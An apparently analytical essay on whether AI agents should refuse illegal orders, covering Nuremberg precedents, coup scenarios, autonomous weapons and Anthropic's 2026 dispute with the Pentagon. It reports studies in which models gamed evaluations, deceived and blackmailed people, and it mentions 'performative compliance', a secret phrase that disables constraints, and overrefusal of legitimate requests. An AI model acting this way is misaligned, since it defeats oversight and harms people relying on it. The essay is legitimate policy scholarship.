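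In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic explicitly compares Claude to a soldier. It reasons that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The standard is legitimacy rather than legality, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even where the law does not forbid the act. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, not those it trains for specialised uses, so it does not settle how a model built for a military customer would respond to President Palmer.

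O'Keefe and colleagues would rather base refusal on law than on a company's values, because elected legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about it, whereas a company that trains its own values into a model represents a narrow group of people. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that following the law can be kept separate from moral values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, and one that follows its spirit has to judge what a rule is for, which requires moral and social reasoning. The law on manifestly unlawful orders gives this objection some support, because the black flag test appeals to conscience rather than legal knowledge.

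### A duty without a guilty mind

Principle IV presupposes a moral choice. The Einsatzgruppen judges said that a soldier is not an automaton, but an AI agent may be one. Most crimes also require a mental state such as intent or knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan concede that saying AI should follow the law is currently like saying that cows or rocks should, because no law applies to them. Precedents about soldiers are of limited use here, because a soldier's duty to refuse comes from a prohibition that already binds him, and legislators have yet to create one for AI agents.

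O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents legal actors, which bear legal duties without necessarily having rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since it protects children and comatose patients while expecting less of them than of competent adults, or nothing at all. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the main historical case of duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado offers less troubling examples. In Spain, investment funds and communities of property owners lack legal personality, but claimants can sue them and regulators can fine them in their own name. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. These examples show that something can be liable even if it is not a legal person. But in each of them human managers read the rules and decide whether to obey, so they do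 not show that it makes sense to address a duty to a machine.

O'Keefe and colleagues think it makes sense to give a machine legal duties once it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. After a stabbing, people blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, it would seem reasonable to require that it do so. The example makes a persuasive case that the blade should retract, but a weaker one that the duty should fall on the knife, because requiring knife makers to fit retracting blades would save the same lives.

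Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents become subjects of law in practice, whatever their legal classification, because their actions either comply with the law or violate it. He points to recent California and New York statutes on the risks of advanced AI, which refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

Judging the act this way still leaves the problem of the mental element. Courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Alternatively, lawmakers could write separate offences for AI agents, with no mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might commit such an offence if it performed the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities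 would have expected the harm.

That standard works fairly well in military cases. Suppose an AI system takes the place of the gunner whose lieutenant tells her that a school is a barracks. If nothing in its information suggested otherwise, it would commit no offence by shelling the building, but it would if its map showed a school. The test for manifestly unlawful orders is already objective in a similar way. The standard does not establish blame, which the Nuremberg judges had to consider when deciding whether defendants deserved punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent the harm, and they say this should matter more to policymakers than whether an AI agent is morally culpable.

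### Design in place of punishment

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents can have legal duties even if nobody can punish them, because the law often shapes conduct in advance, as a speed bump does. For example, states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and the FBI and the armed forces generally do not take convicted felons. Similarly, an AI agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before the government could use it in a sensitive role. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding. They also think that prevention suits public office better than punishment does, because officials should refuse illegal orders, not merely accept the consequences of obeying them.

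Gabriel Weil's draft proposal, which Hernandez Delgado describes, would use rewards. A contract would give trusted human intermediaries a benefit if the AI agent performed as agreed, and they would promise to pass it on in whatever form the agent requested. This would work only for an agent that wants something for itself, and whether AI agents do want things for themselves is part of the dispute.

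The test may be the harder problem. Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal half of the proposal but doubts that developers can make legal compliance last. In some experiments, models recognised that researchers were evaluating them and adjusted their behaviour to pass. In others, AI agents deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit prohibitions. An agent might therefore refuse every illegal order during testing but obey one after deployment, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Hernandez Delgado suggests a benchmark that detects differences in behaviour between contexts, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's self-concept, and monitoring after deployment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also recognise the danger, and add that someone could give the system a secret phrase that switches the constraint off.

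The argument also faces a political difficulty. An AI agent's refusals come from whoever trains it, which in the military case is the government they are supposed to restrain, or its contractor, whereas a recruit joins the army with a conscience the army did not make. Earp and colleagues note that ethical constraints typically bind the user of an AI system but not the designers, who can change them. President Palmer might only need to have the agents retrained before she gave the order, though retraining would take time and involve more people, each of whom could refuse or report it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest further barriers, such as computer chips that run only certified agents and rules that let courts set aside official directives issued by henchmen.

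A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of such roles. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule this out, but they are sceptical because a ban would deprive citizens of benefits, officials may need trusted AI systems to oversee untrusted ones, and foreign rivals might not adopt the same limits. These reasons are stronger for tax offices and regulators than for a unit whose work includes killing people, where a single failure would do much more harm.

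### Whether the machine's duty shields people

Some critics worry that talk of machine agency draws attention away from the people responsible for the machine. If the law blames Cyber SEAL Team Six for the senator's death, the president who gave the order and the company that trained the agents may seem less responsible. Research on delegation makes the worry plausible. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan observed that people seldom tell a delegate to break ethical rules. More often, they define the outcome they want and deliberately ignore the methods.

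The 2025 experiments supported this. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five stayed honest when they could set a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Such a vague goal contains no illegal order to refuse, so a law-following AI would also have to reject illegal means of pursuing it.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the agent's duty would add to human duties, not replace them. Lawmakers could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, forbid people to knowingly possess or use AI henchmen, or make those who deploy them liable without proof of fault. The law on superior orders likewise holds the lieutenant who lied responsible even if it excuses his gunner.

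Their example of a prison warden shows how an injury can leave no one legally responsible if the law makes no provision for AI agents. A prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight is rude to a guard. As a warning to other prisoners, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, which the state would probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, he has no claim against it, because the relevant statute allows suits only against persons. The medical staff are not liable either, since they believed the note was real, and in the example the state is immune.

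The staff are in much the same position as the deceived gunner. A soldier who relied on an AI system's assurance that a school was a barracks could likewise plead a mistake of fact, but the court would have no lying lieutenant to convict in his place. It would have to look for fault among the people who built, chose or supervised the system. Placing a duty on the AI agent does not solve this problem, because victims still need someone to sue if the agent fails in that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that Congress could let people harmed by the federal government's AI henchmen sue the government itself.

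## Who decides that an order to an AI is illegal, and under which law

President Palmer's order to kill her opponent is an easy case, because nobody could seriously call it lawful. Tom Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, contains a harder one. General Rennick commands an American army corps of autonomous armoured vehicles, drones and robots. A single AI system passes his orders to all these machines, which can move without any soldier acting. Rennick tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

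So far this is simply a coup, but in a second version Rennick also produces a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. In it, the office's lawyers argue that the deployment is permitted by the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home against a rebellion. The AI system can verify that the office issued the memorandum, but it considers the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It does not know that the office's recently appointed head is an associate of Rennick's.

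### What to do with the memorandum

If the AI system relied on its own legal judgment, it would refuse, even without knowing about the friendship. It is now plausible that an AI system could have the necessary legal skill. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. But exam questions supply the facts, whereas Rennick controls much of the information his system receives. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that an AI agent reasoning for itself could reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could destabilise the legal order. Higher courts can reverse a judge who adopts an eccentric theory of the constitution, but if Rennick's system adopted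 one, it would direct a whole corps on that basis before anyone could appeal.

Alternatively, the system could predict what a court would decide. This ties its decision to a human authority, but if Rennick's coup succeeded, judges surrounded by his robots might well uphold it. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon. They compare the agent to a federal court applying unclear state law, which has to predict how the state's highest court would rule but may not base the prediction on a judge being easy to bribe. Rennick's system would therefore have to predict how independent judges who knew the facts would rule. They would very probably reject an order to jam Congress's communications, so the system should refuse it.

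Prediction works less well for the many rules that bind the executive branch but seldom reach a court. It also yields only a probability, so someone has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents run some legal risk. That is sensible for a disputed tax rule, where a court can correct a mistake later, but a court could hardly undo the seizure of a legislature. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a single district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, and they suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

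If the system deferred to the official opinion, it would send the corps to the Capitol. Deference has merits, since it leaves the interpretation of the law to the officials responsible for it and matches how the executive branch normally works. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI agents that sometimes reject the president's reading of the law. But under this rule, whoever controls the Office of Legal Counsel also decides which orders the army treats as illegal. Ricardo Alfaro objected in 1950 that everyone below a dictator could plead orders, and a dictator can order legal opinions too. The office can also make serious mistakes without any plot. In 2002 it defined torture so narrowly that it withdrew the opinion two years later.

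Part of the difficulty is factual rather than legal. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, not to a general, and requires a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. The system could accept every legal conclusion in the memorandum and still hold the corps back until it had confirmed that the president had invoked the Act. In a real emergency, this check would probably take minutes. It would expose a general acting alone, but it would not help if the president had joined the plot.

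### Refusing only the obvious

The law demands less of soldiers, who must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. Without the memorandum, Rennick's order would easily count as one. But an order is not manifestly unlawful if its illegality is debatable, and a signed Justice Department opinion makes the illegality of almost any order debatable. Still, the court that tried Eichmann found orders to persecute Jews manifestly unlawful even when they took the form of legislation, so official approval does not always prevent an order from being manifestly unlawful. Much of Rennick's order looks innocent on its face, since troops may take up the same positions to guard a parliament as to capture it. The jamming reveals his purpose, because cutting off a legislature's communications does not protect it. That is probably enough for a refusal even under the narrow test.

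*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a blog post, argues that stationing autonomous drones in every country, with orders to attack that country's leader on the system's own judgment, would not be clearly illegal under existing case law. The post counts a legal position as arguable, even if it is wrong, when prominent scholars or the president's own lawyers have advanced it. On that definition, a standard of clear illegality would rule out very little for a president with inventive lawyers.

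Law-following AI would cover far more illegal orders than a soldier's duty to refuse does, including orders to audit the taxes of the president's opponents. Most of the reasons for sparing soldiers these legal judgments don't apply to an AI agent, which can read the relevant statutes in seconds and faces no court martial. One reason that still applies is that the army needs to be able to count on its orders being carried out.

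Participants in the Cambridge workshop that O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues summarise did not settle how strictly an agent should follow the law, but their discussion suggests that the standard should not be perfect compliance, at least for many laws. Legislators write some rules expecting patchy enforcement, and automatic compliance could give those rules effects that legislators never intended. Developers already have to avoid both overrefusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, and underrefusal, where it helps with harmful ones.

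Participants also considered holding agents to the law's standard of reasonableness. In one study described in the proceedings, human jurors judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models showed the same tendency. If models match ordinary people's reactions that closely, they might apply the black flag test fairly well, since it depends on what an ordinary person would recognise. But negligence is very different from atrocity, and in other studies the models and the humans sometimes disagreed.

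A workable standard would probably vary with the harm an order could cause. An agent could give officials the benefit of the doubt about whether an order breaks a procurement rule, but refuse to help take over a government unless it had strong evidence that the order was lawful.

### When the law itself is wicked

All these approaches assume that the law is worth following, which the Nuremberg lawyers could not do. Principle II of the 1950 formulation provides that a person remains responsible for an international crime even if domestic law imposes no penalty for it. The Charter likewise counted extermination, deportation and persecution as crimes against humanity whether or not they broke the law of the country where they took place.

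If an AI agent had worked in the German civil service in 1941 and followed only German law, it might have refused to help with the mass shootings, because they were based on secret orders and the penal code still prohibited murder. But it would have had no reason to refuse to apply the published decree that stripped deported Jews of their citizenship and property. It could therefore have taken part, without breaking any statute, in what the Tribunal later punished as persecution.

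O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that an AI system that rigorously follows an autocracy's laws may become a potent tool for repression, because it could prevent acts of resistance or take part in compulsory surveillance of dissidents. They write that law-following AI promotes the rule of law in a republic but may promote "rule by law" in an autocracy. They list the problem as a question for future research. Elsewhere, they say that the law need not be the only constraint on AI agents, and that agents may engage in moral reasoning of their own.

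An agent that must refuse illegal orders need not obey every legal one, so its designers can add other grounds for refusal. But this doesn't work when the law requires people to do wrong and the agent puts its legal duties first. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and such an agent would have had to help.

Designers could instead make agents refuse international crimes whatever domestic law says, as Principle II suggests. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi 2025) develops the related idea of AI agents that follow treaties. Putting international law first would close the worst gap, but someone would still have to decide what that law requires, and governments and their critics disagree about it. American officials defended the second strike on the drug boat as lawful, while others saw it as the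 killing of shipwrecked survivors. In such a case, an agent told to put international law first would have to decide who was right, usually without a court to consult. Davidson's hard cases include an order that is lawful domestically but conflicts with international law.

Some dangerous orders break no law. In another of Davidson's scenarios, machines carry out all the American military's orders without question, but command remains divided among thousands of officers, so directing the whole force requires many people to cooperate. Someone with full legal authority then orders an AI system to connect everything to one terminal. Anyone who held the terminal, including a thief, could direct the entire military. The law on superior orders would give the system no grounds to refuse, because building a terminal is not a crime.

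### Weapons that refuse

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues point out that a weapon with lax targeting rules would harm civilians unnecessarily, while an overcautious one might refuse to engage a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. Designers of such weapons have few precise legal rules to build in. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and some lawyers hold that nobody can calculate that advantage in the abstract. States also often consider it largely impossible to define when civilians have joined the fighting and so become lawful targets.

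Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they "cannot…refuse an illegal order". Arthur Holland Michel quotes this objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), an essay for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, and observes that it implies weapons able to refuse would be less of a problem.

Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue for building machines that check commanders' orders and can refuse them. The laws of war oblige commanders to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Grimal and Pollard think this duty will eventually require commanders to use such AI systems and respect their refusals. In their design, several separate components each make one determination. The machine continuously verifies the target and assesses whether the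 expected civilian harm is proportionate. It also checks for human flaws behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and rejects the order if it finds them, even when the attack would be legal.

They contrast two national standards for human soldiers. An American soldier may disobey an order only when the act is clearly unlawful. German practice also requires an order to be compatible with human dignity and of "use for service", meaning it must serve a military purpose. The German standard would help with Rennick because it covers the purpose of an order as well as whether a statute permits it. A general's private bid for power serves no military purpose, regardless of what a memorandum concludes.

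Grimal and Pollard's own test goes further than either country's, and too far. A commander who hates the enemy may still order a necessary and lawful attack, and a machine that rejected the order because of his motives could get his soldiers killed. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the mechanism that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft, and acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet in 2019. The comparison fits both the protection such a system could offer and the harm it could do if it malfunctioned.

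Holland Michel objects that stopping someone from breaking the law is not the same as enabling him to comply with it. If a weapon refuses a commander's unlawful order, the commander has neither followed the law nor broken it, and he has lost some of his capacity to choose to follow it. The better the weapon is at enforcing the law, the more of that capacity he loses. Holland Michel concludes that this makes it harder to meet the widely accepted standards of human responsibility for using autonomous weapons.

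As stated, this objection seems to count equally against human refusals that the law requires. A gunner who refuses to shell a school frustrates her lieutenant's intention just as completely, yet the law requires her to refuse. The lieutenant has still made his choice by giving the order. The objection is stronger as a prediction about commanders' habits. A commander who expects the weapon to catch every unlawful order may stop checking for himself, and after a massacre he could plead that the machine had not objected. Courts spent decades limiting the defense of superior orders, and this plea would give commanders a similar excuse based on a subordinate's silence.

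Existing law does not clearly require weapons to be able to refuse illegal orders. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, the laws of war mainly regulate how armies use weapons and ban only a few because of their design, such as biological and poisoned weapons. They think a design requirement fits best where a state has no other way to ensure that its forces use an AI system lawfully.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

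In 2026 a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI reached the American courts. The facts here come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, which were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model, so the dispute was never about Claude refusing individual orders.

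In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He also said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day".

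This comparison resembles the argument for law-following AI, since both treat the human soldier as a safeguard that automation removes. But Amodei did not mention illegal orders, and critical judgment involves much more than recognizing them, such as telling a fighter from a farmer. He also wanted to rule out uses that the law might permit. A soldier's duty to disobey is no precedent for that, because it has never covered lawful orders. Anthropic's position is closer to that of a supplier who declines a contract, and Amodei accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

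The Pentagon argued that the government, not a vendor, decides how to use its weapons within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. His under secretary Emil Michael, quoted in Reason (2026), dismissed the worry about surveillance, saying the department would never violate the Fourth Amendment because doing so is illegal. According to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need*, a Pentagon official likewise said Anthropic's wording was unnecessary because the department's own rules already required human judgment in decisions to kill. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

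Anthropic's supporters should take seriously the democratic argument that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Company rules are also easy to change. Efthimia Bechrakis notes in *Code of War* that OpenAI removed its broad prohibition on military uses in 2024. Michael's answer is much weaker, because it does not address surveillance that is currently legal and assumes that a department never breaks the law. In practice, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" applies the rule of deference, because the government's own lawyers would normally decide what is lawful, and Rennick's memorandum would therefore satisfy it.

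When Anthropic did not give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. On 27 August the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, though it accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier. The government also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The court found no sign of malice in the incident. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

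A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case about a designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within his authority. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

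Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* describes draft rules that would extend the "all lawful use" standard beyond the military to civilian AI contracts. The rules come from the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing.
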